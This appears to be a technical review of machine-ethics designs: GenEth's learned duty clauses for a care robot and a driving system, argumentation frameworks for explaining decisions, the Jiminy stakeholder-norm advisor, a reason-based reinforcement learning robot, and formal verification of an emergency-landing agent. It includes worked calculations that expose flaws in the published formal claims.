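| The driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, −2) |
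| The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2) | (0, −2, 2) |

Given only the case of the driver who avoids the object, GenEth starts from the bounds (−2, −2, −2) and raises the autonomy bound to −1. The resulting clause, (−2, −2, −1), still covers the positive case but no longer covers the negative one.

The example of the weaving driver adds a negative case, (0, −2, 2), which this clause wrongly covers, so GenEth raises the clause's bound for lane-keeping to −1. The example also adds a positive case, (0, 2, −2), which the clause misses because the loss of autonomy is too large, so GenEth starts a new clause at (−2, −2, −2). GenEth has to raise the new clause's bound for lane-keeping to 1, because at 0 or below the clause would cover (0, 0, −2), the negative case from the driver who avoided the object.

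The principle now has two clauses, (−2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, −2). Under the second, an action is preferable if it is at least one point better for lane-keeping, regardless of how it compares on the other two duties.

When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, no bounds can fit both. GenEth treats this as a sign that the description is missing something. The ethicist must either widen one of the scales or name a duty that distinguishes the cases, which is then added to the program's list.

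Anderson and Anderson call the finished principle complete and consistent with respect to its training cases. Outside those cases, the five clauses that GenEth learned from all six driving cases can give seriously wrong answers. One clause requires only that an action be at least one point better for staying in lane, and another only that it be at least one point better for preventing imminent harm to people. If the car can avoid a pedestrian by leaving its lane, staying is preferable under the first clause and swerving under the second, so the principle treats the choice as a draw. None of the six cases set lane-keeping against a person's safety, so nothing forced GenEth to raise the relevant bounds. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything a driving system might do. They expect further cases to refine the principle, and they compared GenEth's output with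 ethicists' answers.

### Why warning comes first

The care robot's principle has ten clauses:

| Clause | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Interact | Respect autonomy | Prevent immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| u2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
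| u5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| u7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

A bound of −4 has no effect, because scores run from −2 to 2 and no difference can be lower.

Warning and notifying differ only on respecting autonomy, where warning scores one point higher. Warn minus notify is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). This difference meets clause u5, which requires an action to be no more than one point worse on readiness and no worse on any other duty. Notify minus warn is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0), which meets none of the ten clauses. Warning therefore ranks above notifying.

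The comparison with charging involves a real trade-off:

| | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Interact | Respect autonomy | Prevent immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warn minus charge | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bounds in u7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Every difference is at least as high as the bound beneath it, so warning ranks above charging under u7. This clause nearly gives harm prevention absolute priority. A one-point advantage in preventing harm outweighs any loss of readiness, interaction or autonomy, provided the action is not much worse for honouring commitments or doing good and no worse for preventing immobility.

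The other pairs work the same way. In each of the fifteen pairs, the clauses favour one action over the other and never the reverse. The full order is warn, notify, wait, charge, engage, remind.

In other situations, a different duty can determine the choice. In a table from slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, reminding scores 1 for honouring commitments, the other five actions score −1, and all six score 0 for preventing harm. The slides list reminding as the preferred action. The ten clauses give the same answer through u8, under which a one-point advantage in honouring commitments outweighs any loss of autonomy and a moderate loss of readiness or good.

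Changing a few scores would change the robot's decision to warn the patient. If the ethicist had given notifying a 2 for preventing harm, perhaps because an overseer can come and help, notify minus warn would be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0). That meets u7, so the robot would call the overseer without warning the patient. If instead the robot had an input for yesterday's vomiting, the ethicist might score both warning and notifying −1 for harm, since both put pressure on the patient to take another tablet. Then u4 would rank waiting above every other action.

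### The decision as arguments

Liao and colleagues translate these comparisons into assumption-based argumentation. Such a framework has rules and assumptions, and each assumption has a contrary, the statement that contradicts it. An argument uses rules to derive a conclusion from assumptions. If that conclusion is the contrary of an assumption, the argument attacks every argument that relies on that assumption.

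For the care robot, each assumption is that the consequences of a particular action, as its row of scores describes them, are acceptable. There are two types of rule:

- An action rule supports carrying out an action if its consequences are acceptable.
- A principle rule applies when a clause ranks one action above another. If the higher-ranked action's consequences are acceptable, then the lower-ranked action's are not.

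Only actions that satisfy at least one duty get an action rule. Reminding and engaging have no positive scores, so they drop out. The remaining four actions produce ten arguments:

| Argument | Assumes acceptable consequences of | Clause | Concludes | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | Charge | none | Charge | nothing |
| X2 | Warn | none | Warn | nothing |
| X3 | Notify | none | Notify | nothing |
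| X4 | Wait | none | Wait | nothing |
| X5 | Warn | u7 | Charging is not acceptable | X1 |
| X6 | Notify | u7 | Charging is not acceptable | X1 |
| X7 | Wait | u4 | Charging is not acceptable | X1 |
| X8 | Warn | u5 | Notifying is not acceptable | X3, X6, X10 |
| X9 | Warn | u7 | Waiting is not acceptable | X4, X7 |
| X10 | Notify | u7 | Waiting is not acceptable | X4, X7 |

X8 attacks three arguments because all three assume that the consequences of notifying are acceptable.

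Nothing attacks X2, X5, X8 or X9, because they rest only on the assumption that the consequences of warning are acceptable, and no argument contradicts it. All four therefore belong to the grounded extension. Together they attack the other six arguments: X5 attacks X1, X8 attacks X3, X6 and X10, and X9 attacks X4 and X7. The extension is therefore {X2, X5, X8, X9}. The attacks form no loops, so the preferred and stable rules give the same result, and warning is sceptically justified.

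The table shows why the robot rejects charging. X1, the argument for charging, fails because X5 attacks it and nothing attacks X5. X5 rests on u7 and the scores for warning. Warning does more to prevent harm, and under this principle that outweighs its disadvantages in readiness and autonomy. Both actions score −1 for the duty to do good, so it plays no part in the explanation. X6 and X7 also count against charging, but X8 and X9 defeat them.

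The explanation for warning is less informative. X2 belongs to the extension because nothing attacks it, which means that no other action ranked higher. Liao and colleagues put this in moral terms, saying that preventing harm overrides warning's violations of autonomy and of the duty to do good. That wording is a little misleading, since the clauses only compare actions two at a time. The violation of the duty to do good matters when warning is compared with waiting, which scores two points higher on that duty, but makes no difference when warning is compared with charging or notifying.

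A reviewer who thinks u7 protects autonomy too little cannot enter that objection in the framework. Liao and colleagues initially describe the clauses as open to attack, but for simplicity they then allow only the consequences of actions as assumptions. As a result, no argument can defeat a clause, though a clause can still defeat an action. Strictly, their definition of an argument then leaves no place for a clause among the premises, but entering each clause as a fact would fix this.

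X5 may also not describe a comparison the robot made. The robot sorts its actions, and efficient sorting routines skip some comparisons. If a routine has found that warning ranks above notifying and notifying above charging, it need not compare warning with charging. X5 would still be a correct application of the principle, but not a record of the robot's reasoning. An audit trail should distinguish the comparisons the robot made from those someone reconstructed later.

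### When the battery readings conflict

The steps so far treat the robot's perceptions as facts, but sensors can be wrong. Liao and colleagues add a second framework that resolves conflicts between sensor readings before the moral comparison begins.

In their example the patient has again refused her medication, but now the robot perceives both a low battery and a full one. It also perceives that the battery is abnormal, an input added to the original ten. The three assumptions are that the battery is full, that it is low, and that it is not abnormal. A low reading implies that the battery is not full. A full reading implies that the battery is not low, but only if it is not abnormal.

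| Argument | Assumes | Concludes | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Full | Full | nothing |
| B2 | Low | Low | nothing |
| B3 | Not abnormal | Not abnormal | nothing |
| B4 | Low | Not full | B1, B5 |
| B5 | Full and not abnormal | Not low | B2, B4 |
| B6 | nothing | Abnormal | B3, B5 |

Nothing attacks B6, where the fault is given as a fact, and B6 defeats B3 and B5. B5 was the only argument against B2 and B4, so both survive, and B4 defeats B1. The extension is {B2, B4, B6}, which means the battery is low, not full, and abnormal.

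B4 and B5 attack each other, so the framework contains a cycle, although Liao and colleagues call it acyclic. Only the fault report, B6, resolves the conflict. Without it there would be two preferred extensions, one with a low battery and one with a full battery. Liao and colleagues define a justified situation as one in which the framework settles every assumption, so the robot would have no justified situation from which to score its actions. They do not specify what it should do then. Testers should try this case, since two sensors can disagree without either reporting a fault.

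Once the readings are settled, the robot generates a new table of scores. Charging rises from 1 to 2 on readiness, and reminding and engaging fall from −1 to −2. The other scores stay the same, and the robot still decides to warn.

### Checking the example

The checks below are calculations from the tables and definitions in the paper's preprint, not published findings. They confirm the robot's choice in both situations, but they also show errors in the rules and cases in which the agent and its framework would give different results.

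The rules change when the battery is low, although Liao and colleagues state that they stay the same. Charge minus wait is now 3 for readiness, −2 for doing good and 0 elsewhere, which exactly meets u9. Wait minus charge is −3 and 2, which still meets u4. By the paper's definition, neither action is now preferable to the other, whereas waiting was preferable with a full battery. The framework therefore needs an extra argument in which charging counts against waiting. The robot still chooses to warn because X5 defeats the new argument, so anyone who checked only the final action would miss the mistake.

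The original list of rules is also too short. The paper's definition requires a rule for each clause that ranks one action above another, and some pairs of actions meet more than one clause. Warning ranks above notifying under u3 as well as u5, and both warning and notifying rank above charging under u10 as well as u7. The four remaining actions should therefore have nine principle rules instead of six. The missing rules don't change the outcome, but they could improve the explanation, because u3 requires an advantage in respecting autonomy, which is the actual difference between warning and notifying, while u5 requires no advantage.

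The definition allows an action to be compared with itself, which would cause a worse problem for a program that followed it literally. Such a comparison gives a difference of zero on every duty, which meets u5, so each action would produce an argument against itself and none would be justified. Liao and colleagues clearly intend comparisons only between different actions, and a programmer would have to add that condition.

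These are slips in a worked example. A larger problem is the paper's general claim that the argumentation framework is a sound and complete representation of the agent. This means that the agent could choose an action if, and only if, that action is credulously justified in the framework. If the agent has only one possible choice, that action should also be the only sceptically justified one. If the claim held for every table of scores, a certifier could study the framework in place of the robot, but it fails for some invented scores within the permitted ranges.

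The framework leaves out actions that satisfy no duty, which Liao and colleagues regard as "a priori less ethically preferable". This causes a problem when the clauses do not rank those actions lower. Suppose the robot can either stand still, which scores 0 on everything, or charge, which scores 1 for readiness and −1 for preventing harm. Under u7, standing still ranks above charging, so the robot stands still. But the framework has no action rule for standing still and leaves its consequences out of the assumptions, so the only argument is the one for charging, and nothing attacks it. Charging is therefore sceptically justified, even though it harms the patient and the robot would not choose it. Building rules for every action would remove this problem.

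A different failure occurs when the preferences run in a circle. Take three actions that all score 1 for respecting autonomy, so that each has an action rule, and that differ only in readiness and doing good:

| Action | Stay ready | Do good |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 2 | −1 |
| Visit | −2 | 1 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

- Dock minus visit is (4, −2), so docking ranks above visiting under u9.
- Visit minus stay is (−2, 1), so visiting ranks above staying under u4.
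- Stay minus dock is (−2, 1), so staying ranks above docking under u4.

Each of these preferences holds in only one direction. They form a circle because u4 allows the robot to give up as many as three points of readiness for one point of good. Going from docking to staying lowers readiness by two points, and going from staying to visiting lowers it by two more. Each step is within u4's limit, but the total loss is four points, and u9 gives priority to readiness when the loss is that large.

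The three arguments attack one another in a cycle. The argument that docking makes visiting unacceptable attacks the argument that visiting makes staying unacceptable, which attacks the argument that staying makes docking unacceptable, which in turn attacks the first. No nonempty conflict-free set of arguments can defend itself, so the grounded extension and the only preferred extension are both empty. There is also no stable extension, and no action is justified.

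Given circular preferences, a sorting routine would still return a list, but its first item would depend on the order in which the actions were entered. The robot would then act without any accepted argument to support its action. The formal claim might still technically hold, because Liao and colleagues define the agent's choice as the first action in an ordering and do not specify what counts as an ordering when preferences are circular. If nothing does, the agent has no choice to match. That would not help a reviewer explain why the robot had docked.

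Removing circles is not enough to save the claim. Consider three actions that all score 1 for doing good and differ on three other duties:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 2 | −2 |

A ranks above B under u8, and B ranks above C under u3. No clause compares A with C, because the four-point gap in readiness is too large. The natural ordering is A, B, C, so the agent should choose A. But the framework accepts the arguments for both A and C. The only argument against C comes from B, and A defeats B, so no undefeated argument against C remains.

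This exposes a mistake in the proof. Liao and colleagues reason that if some action ranks above C, the argument for C cannot belong to an acceptable set. But Dung's theory allows other arguments in the set to defend it by attacking its attacker, as happens here. A certifier would see two sceptically justified actions in a single extension, although the robot can do only one and its own principle ranks C below B.

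Both examples depend on the learned preferences not being transitive. Preferences are transitive if, whenever A ranks above B and B above C, A also ranks above C. Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can define a transitive relation over actions, but these ten clauses do not. A weighted sum of duty scores would guarantee transitivity, because it gives each action a single number. Anderson and Anderson reject weighted sums, arguing from an earlier proof of their own that these cannot capture how duties interact. Their clauses let different duties take priority in different circumstances, but the learning procedure does not ensure that the resulting preferences are consistent with one another.

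It is unclear whether the care robot could ever meet such a case. Charging a low battery scores 2 for readiness and −1 for doing good, just as docking does, and waiting is only one point away from the scores for visiting, but the decision tree may never produce a full circle. A program could easily check this before anyone installed the robot, because ten yes-or-no perceptions allow at most 1,024 situations, each with fifteen pairs of actions. It could list every situation with a circle, a broken chain or a tie. Designers could then ask ethicists for more cases, or decide what the robot should do when its principle gives no clear answer.

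### From clauses back to cases

Even where the agent and the framework agree, the explanation for rejecting charging stops at u7. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not represented how the principle relates to the cases that produced it. They leave this to future work and suggest that representing the relation could further explain the robot's choices.

Some of the necessary records may already exist, because GenEth's interface displays a graph that links each case to the clause it satisfies. Anderson and Anderson propose using such cases to support an action by analogy. An extended X5 could then cite the ethicists' verdicts behind u7 as well as the clause itself.

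The cases would also show why the clause's bound for autonomy is −4, which allows the clause to apply even when the loss of autonomy is the greatest possible. The ethicists may have considered severe intrusions on a patient's autonomy and decided that preventing harm justified them. But GenEth starts this bound at −4 and raises it only when it needs to exclude a negative case, so the bound would also be −4 if the cases included no patient with a good reason to refuse.

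## Who supplies the values: stakeholders and human judges

The care robot's priorities came from ethicists, who judged example cases before the robot met any patients. Two other designs get their priorities from different people. Jiminy collects norms from everyone with a stake in a device and looks for a recommendation that their arguments jointly support. A reason-based artificial moral agent starts with no moral rules and learns them from a judge who corrects its behaviour. With either design, an audit trail would show priorities that particular people chose, and a reviewer would want to know who those people were and why their choice should count.

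### Norms from three parties

Liao, Pardo and colleagues, in *The Jiminy Advisor*, propose a component that a device consults in ethically sensitive situations. The stakeholders cannot be on call for every decision, so an engineer asks them beforehand what the device should do and stores each one's answers as a set of norms. There are three types:

- A constitutive norm classifies something. For example, registering a company in Norway counts as doing business there.
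- A regulative norm creates an obligation. A company that does business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection law.
- A permissive norm creates an exception to an obligation. A professional who must keep clients' secrets may reveal them if a client threatens someone.

When arguments built from these norms conflict, facts take priority over everything else, and constitutive and permissive norms take priority over regulative ones. Two obligations have equal priority unless something else ranks one above the other.

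The paper's running example is a smart speaker whose recordings suggest a danger to many lives. The stakeholders are the manufacturer, the user and the law. They give rise to six arguments:

| Argument | Whose norms | Starts from | Concludes | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Law | The manufacturer made the speaker | Comply with the law | Privacy |
| Privacy | User | The speaker collects data | Protect users' privacy | Law, Report, Collect |
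| Report | User | The data reveal a threat | Report the threat to the authorities | nothing |
| Collect | Manufacturer | The data reveal a threat | Collect data without users' permission | Law, Privacy, GDPR |
| Norway | Manufacturer | The manufacturer is on Norway's company register | It does business in Norway | nothing |
| GDPR | Manufacturer and law | It does business in Norway | Comply with the GDPR | Collect |

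The attacks come from a list of which conclusions contradict which, and all the stakeholders have to share it. Some entries are odd. For example, complying with the law is listed as contradicting protecting privacy, although the GDPR is a privacy law. Collecting data without permission is listed as attacking complying with the law, but not the other way round. The list affects the result as much as the norms do, so a reviewer should ask who wrote it.

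### Four attempts at agreement

A moral dilemma arises in Jiminy when the sets of arguments it could accept contain contradictory obligations. In this example, those sets are preferred extensions. Jiminy checks for dilemmas at four levels.

At the first level, it considers each stakeholder alone. The law's only obligation is to comply with the law, and the manufacturer's is to collect data. The user has two conflicting norms, but Privacy attacks Report and Report does not attack back, so the user is left with privacy alone. The three results contradict one another.

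At the second level, Jiminy puts everyone's arguments into one framework, which now has two preferred extensions, {Collect, Report, Norway} and {Privacy, Norway}. Law belongs to neither, because Collect attacks it and the only argument that could defend it against Collect is Privacy, which also attacks Law. The paper lists the conflict between law and privacy as solved at this level, but the conflict disappears only because Law is excluded.

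At the third level Jiminy lets a single argument use norms from several stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm about Norway and the law's norm about data protection together produce the GDPR argument, which had not existed before. It attacks Collect and so brings Law back into play. The result is three preferred extensions instead of two:

- comply with the law, comply with the GDPR and report the threat;
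- collect data and report the threat;
- comply with the GDPR and protect privacy.

Pooling norms made the disagreement worse here, but it can also help. In a variant of the example, the law replaces its GDPR norm with a permission not to protect privacy. This permission defeats both Privacy and Collect, leaving only one extension, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the threat.

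The fourth level uses norms that belong to Jiminy itself and rank the stakeholders according to the circumstances. If the speaker collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. The law also outranks the user if there is a threat, but otherwise the user outranks the law. Jiminy accepts a set of arguments only if it is still an extension under the ranking that the set itself supports. In the example, Law now defeats both Privacy and Collect. Since Privacy was the only argument against Report, Report is accepted. The speaker therefore complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat. It does not protect the user's privacy or collect data without permission.

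### Who ranks the stakeholders

The recommendation depends on the ranking norms. In a footnote, the paper assumes that these norms are given and notes that their source varies by domain. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes an earlier version of the system, which also takes its ranking of values as given. In one example, a smart home detects marijuana in a teenager's room. The law's argument supports calling the police, and the parents' and manufacturer's arguments oppose it. The given ranking puts legality first, so the home calls the police if it compares the highest-ranked value on each side. If it compares the lowest-ranked values instead, the two sides tie, because both appeal to health, which comes last.

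The later version drops any fixed ranking of values or stakeholders because people may not agree on one. People would probably agree more easily that the law should come first when lives are at stake than that it should always come first. But somebody still has to write the narrower rule, and a stakeholder who is worse off under it may object.

It is worth checking how much each ranking norm matters. The following results are calculations from the paper's definitions, not published findings.

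If the user outranks the law despite the threat, the speaker protects privacy, complies with the GDPR and reports nothing. So this one norm determines whether the speaker reports the threat.

Surprisingly, the GDPR argument would still beat the Collect argument if the manufacturer outranked the law. This follows from how the paper compares arguments that use several stakeholders' norms. One argument beats another if it uses at least one stakeholder that the other does not, and if all such stakeholders outrank those that only the other uses. GDPR uses the law and the manufacturer, while Collect uses only the manufacturer. Since Collect uses no stakeholder that GDPR lacks, GDPR wins whatever the ranking. Read literally, the definition would also let a norm beat a fact, because facts come from no stakeholder. Requiring each argument to use a stakeholder the other lacks would fix both problems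 without changing the published recommendation.

The outcome also depends on which stakeholder supplies each norm. When the paper introduces its example, it attributes the norm about complying with the law to the manufacturer, but the formal version attributes it to the law. If the norm belonged to the manufacturer, no ranking norm would place it above the user's privacy norm, and the dilemma would remain after all four levels. An audit trail for such a system therefore needs to record who supplied each norm and how the engineer decided that.

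### What the explanation offers each party

Jiminy explains a recommendation by showing how it follows from facts and norms and what happened to each objection. Liao, Pardo and colleagues argue that a dialogue built from the arguments can explain the recommendation to ordinary people, which a formal proof does not do, even though it may satisfy a regulator.

The manufacturer can learn that the arguments for complying with the law and the GDPR defeated its argument for collecting data. The user can learn that privacy was overridden because the law outranks users when there is a threat. Each can also see what would have happened under the rejected alternatives.

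For the user, though, the explanation could be accurate and still misleading. The speaker reported the threat because of one of the user's own norms, but at the first level, when Jiminy considered the user's norms by themselves, privacy defeated reporting. The speaker could truthfully tell the user "I followed a norm that you gave me", even though the user's norms taken together supported the opposite. The explanation also gives no reason for the ranking, so a user who asks why the law comes first will learn only that Jiminy has a norm that puts it first.

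### Reasons learned from corrections

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) starts from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Dargasz argues that adding rewards for good deeds and penalties for bad ones commits the designer to consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong, and that a fixed set of rules commits the designer to a rule-based ethical theory. Nobody has shown which kind of theory is correct, but people still act competently by responding to reasons, such as the fact that someone is drowning. Dargasz wants a machine to do the same.

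The test case is a robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. If it bumps into someone on the bridge, that person may fall into the river. People may also fall in by themselves, and they cannot get out without the robot's help.

The robot's reasoning follows a theory by the philosopher John Horty. Its basic unit is the default rule, which links a fact to an obligation that the fact supports unless something overrides it. The robot needs two:

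- *Bridge*: if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.
- *Rescue*: if someone is in the water, rescue them.

A priority order may rank one rule above another. To decide what it must do, the robot looks for a set of rules it can consistently act on, which Horty calls a proper scenario. A set qualifies if it contains exactly those rules that pass three tests, given the facts and the set itself:

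- The rule's condition holds, so the rule is triggered.
- The obligations in the set do not rule out the rule's own obligation. If they do, the rule is conflicted.
- No triggered rule of higher priority supports an incompatible obligation. If one does, the rule is defeated.

Suppose one person is drowning and another is standing between the robot and the water, so that the robot cannot obey both rules. Without a priority order, {*Bridge*} is a proper scenario. Both rules are triggered, but accepting *Bridge* makes *Rescue* conflicted, so only *Bridge* remains. By the same reasoning, {*Rescue*} is a proper scenario. The robot picks one at random, since doing nothing could be worse, and a record of its reasoning would look equally orderly either way.

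Suppose the robot picks *Bridge* and waits. The judge replies that it should have rescued, an obligation supported by the fact that someone was in the water. The robot adds this rule if it doesn't already have it, ranks it above every rule it has just acted on, and adds any other rankings that this implies. The next time the two duties clash, *Rescue* defeats *Bridge*, so {*Rescue*} is the only proper scenario left.

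This way of teaching may be too simple. The new rule moves above everything in the set the robot acted on, including any duties that had nothing to do with the mistake. Dargasz's robot also uses a version of Horty's theory in which reasons cannot change the priorities. In another version they can, much as Jiminy's ranking norms depend on whether there is a threat.

### Keeping behaviour within the obligations

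To turn the robot's obligations into movements, Dargasz divides them into constraints and goals. If the robot has only constraints, it continues its delivery, and a filter called a shield removes any move that, by a trained network's estimate, is too likely to violate them. If it has a moral goal, such as a rescue, it sets the delivery aside, and a separately trained network controls the robot until the rescue is complete.

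Two obligations conflict if no single next move satisfies both. The only move that counts as satisfying a goal is the one the rescue network prefers. If that move is to step onto an occupied square of the bridge, the robot detects a conflict even when it could wait one step and still arrive in time.

Dargasz tested the design in simulated grid worlds. The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules that taught the robot to put rescue first, though a human or a group of the system's stakeholders could fill that role. The networks trained separately, and the robot then received 100 episodes of corrections. Dargasz also trained a second agent for comparison, using combined moral and delivery rewards weighted so that the best strategy would always put moral rewards first. Each row below covers 1,000 runs. In the first two rows, people always fell when pushed. In the last two, every run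 began with the two duties in conflict, and a push made someone fall half the time.

| Agent and situation | Runs with someone in the water | Successful rescues | People pushed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based, ordinary runs | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Reward-trained, ordinary runs | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| Reason-based, 10% chance of drowning at each step | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| Reason-based, 30% chance of drowning at each step | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |

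Both agents delivered every parcel in the ordinary runs. The reason-based robot pushed people into the water only in the 44 runs where its duties conflicted, as its priorities required. But those pushes were unnecessary, because in that world the robot could wait for the person to move and still save the one in the water. The reward-trained agent had learned to wait. It rescued more people because it had also learned where they usually fell in and went there in advance.

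Dargasz defends the robot's priorities on the ground that the judge did not know how long people could stay afloat or how likely a push was to knock someone in, so putting rescue first was arguably sound. This seems a fair defence of the judge, but it is less convincing as a defence of the robot's action, since a person on the bridge ended up in the river for nothing. The last row is even harder to accept, because the robot pushed in more people than it rescued and its priorities stayed the same. Dargasz grants that signs of distress should inform a judge's verdict in the real world, but finds it unclear how much the risk must change before the order of priorities should be reversed.

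In other tests, the robot had the judge's reasons and priorities but did not act as the judge thought they required. The judge understood the rule against pushing to mean that the robot should stay off an occupied bridge. The robot's network had learned only to avoid collisions, so the robot walked up close to people. The judge also expected the robot to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it rescued whoever was nearest.

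A more serious failure occurred in a world with two bridges, where a person permanently blocked the left one. Dargasz moved this person to the right bridge without retraining the robot, and it pushed people in 438 times in 1,000 runs. The robot never detected a conflict because the network behind the shield had not learned that the right bridge could be dangerous, so the shield allowed the move. Retraining that network stopped the pushing, but the robot then reached its destination in only 586 runs because it kept heading for a bridge it could no longer enter. It delivered every parcel after the delivery network was retrained too. A reviewer who inspected only the robot's rules and priorities would have found nothing wrong throughout.

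### People without a voice

Liao, Pardo and colleagues hold that everyone whom a system's moral behaviour affects should have a chance to contribute, including people who merely share a space with it. But their example gives no norms to guests, whom the speaker may record, or to strangers, whom the threat may endanger. In the 2019 version, the teenager is a stakeholder only as part of the family, and contributes only the claim that smoking for medical purposes would not count as illegal. An observation that the smoking was recreational defeats this claim. The norms about whom to alert come from the parents.

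Adding stakeholders is technically easy, and the journal paper notes that designers can subdivide the broad groups, for example by separating a device's owners from people who lease it. But dividing a group changes which arguments the ranking norms favour, so the choice of groups is a moral decision that someone makes before Jiminy starts. The paper also acknowledges that stakeholders must foresee the situations their norms will cover. It argues that lawmakers have the same difficulty, and that engineers can amend the norms when a new danger appears, just as lawmakers amend the law. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who is harmed before the norms are amended and has no way to propose an amendment.

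In the reason-based design, all moral input comes through the judge. Dargasz suggests that the judge could be a group of stakeholders, which would let more people take part. But the robot accepts only one obligation and one reason at a time, so the group would have to settle its disagreements before answering. If a judge ranks a rescue above the safety of people on the bridge, those people may also be the last to find out.

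### When the judge errs

Jiminy copes well with an inconsistent stakeholder. The user's two norms contradict each other, and the framework treats this as one more conflict to resolve. Factual mistakes do more damage because all the stakeholders reason from the same facts. If the speaker mistakes a film for a real emergency, the false alarm both creates the obligation to report and ranks the law above the user. Without the alarm, the user would outrank the law and the speaker would protect privacy. Liao, Pardo and colleagues recognise that people may dispute whether a situation is life-threatening and suggest that they could settle this by argument too, but in the worked example nobody can question the threat.

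The reason-based robot handles inconsistent corrections badly. Suppose the judge first teaches it to rank *Rescue* above *Bridge*. In a later conflict the robot acts on *Rescue*, and the judge, who may have changed their mind or handed over to a colleague, tells it that it should have followed *Bridge*. The update adds the new ranking but does not remove the old one, so each rule now ranks above the other. By the thesis's definitions, both rules are defeated whenever they conflict. The only proper scenario is the empty set, so the robot has no obligation to follow either rule. It continues delivering its parcel and is permitted to ignore the drowning person and to push the other person into the water.

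Further corrections would not help, because each one ranks the neglected rule above the rules the robot has just acted on, and the robot has acted on none. This is also a calculation from the published procedure, not a test result. A programmer could prevent the problem by deleting the older ranking or by asking the judge to choose. But then the most recent judge would always overrule earlier ones, or the robot would need a rule for deciding between judges, which is what Jiminy's ranking norms are meant to provide.

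A judge who is consistently wrong is harder to detect, because the robot would learn the wrong order perfectly and its record would contain no contradictions. Dargasz answers that people can inspect the reasons and correct them case by case, so the robot's reasoning can improve over time. This works only if someone other than the original judge looks at the record, or if the judge learns from the results.

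### Agreement as evidence

In Jiminy, "agreement" is a technical term, like "justified", and means that the accepted sets contain no contradictory obligations. The stakeholders need not have met, and the user whose privacy argument lost has not consented to the outcome. Liao, Pardo and colleagues reject majority voting and do not claim to have found the correct moral theory. They consider it an advantage that Jiminy can use stakeholders' norms without identifying the moral theory, if any, behind them.

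Agreement among stakeholders at the first level may be stronger evidence that a recommendation is right than agreement at the fourth. In one of the paper's examples, a smart hospital detects smoke and every stakeholder independently recommends sounding the alarm. When people with different interests and knowledge reach the same conclusion separately, that is some reason to think it is right, although they may share a prejudice or a factual mistake. The speaker's recommendation lacks this support. The stakeholders disagreed at every level until a ranking removed the objections, so the result is only as good as the ranking. According to the paper, however, higher levels should give better recommendations because they take more arguments and attacks into account.

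An agreement reached by ranking stakeholders can still be legitimate, meaning that the people it binds have reason to accept how the decision was made even if they dislike the result. The paper suggests that in sensitive applications the stakeholders could agree to accept the recommendation from the earliest level that resolves all dilemmas, so that Jiminy ranks the stakeholders only as a last resort. If they had also approved the ranking norms beforehand, the user would have less reason to complain about losing. A stricter test is whether anyone affected could reasonably reject those norms, including the guests and strangers whom nobody consulted.

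Dargasz makes a stronger claim, that an action is morally justifiable if normative reasons sufficiently support it. The robot meets this standard only if it has learned a comprehensive set of reasons and a plausible order among them, and Dargasz calls ensuring this the main challenge. The judge's approval cannot show that the robot meets the standard, because the judge supplied the order. In the tests, the robot matched the judge's priorities completely but still pushed 44 people into the river when it could have waited.

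## Checking that the rules are followed and that they are right

A robot like Dargasz's can follow its priorities and still act badly, so certifiers need to check the rules as well as whether the robot follows them. They can check both before anyone uses the system, while it is running and after an accident.

### Proving that an agent picks the least bad plan

An uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing may have no good place to land. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built an agent that chooses between plans in such situations, and proved that it chooses as its designers specified. A separate planner supplies the plans. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the planner also labels each plan with the ethical principles it affects, and the agent ranks the plans by the principles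 they would violate.

Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the definitions of an ethical principle and an ethical policy in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. An ethical principle, written Eφ, means that the agent considers it unethical to make φ false or let it become false, where φ is a statement such as "no people are harmed". An ethical policy is a finite set of principles, ranked by how bad it is to violate each. The ranking must compare every pair of principles but allows ties.

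For the aircraft, harming people is the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The planner can offer up to four places to land:

| Landing place | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

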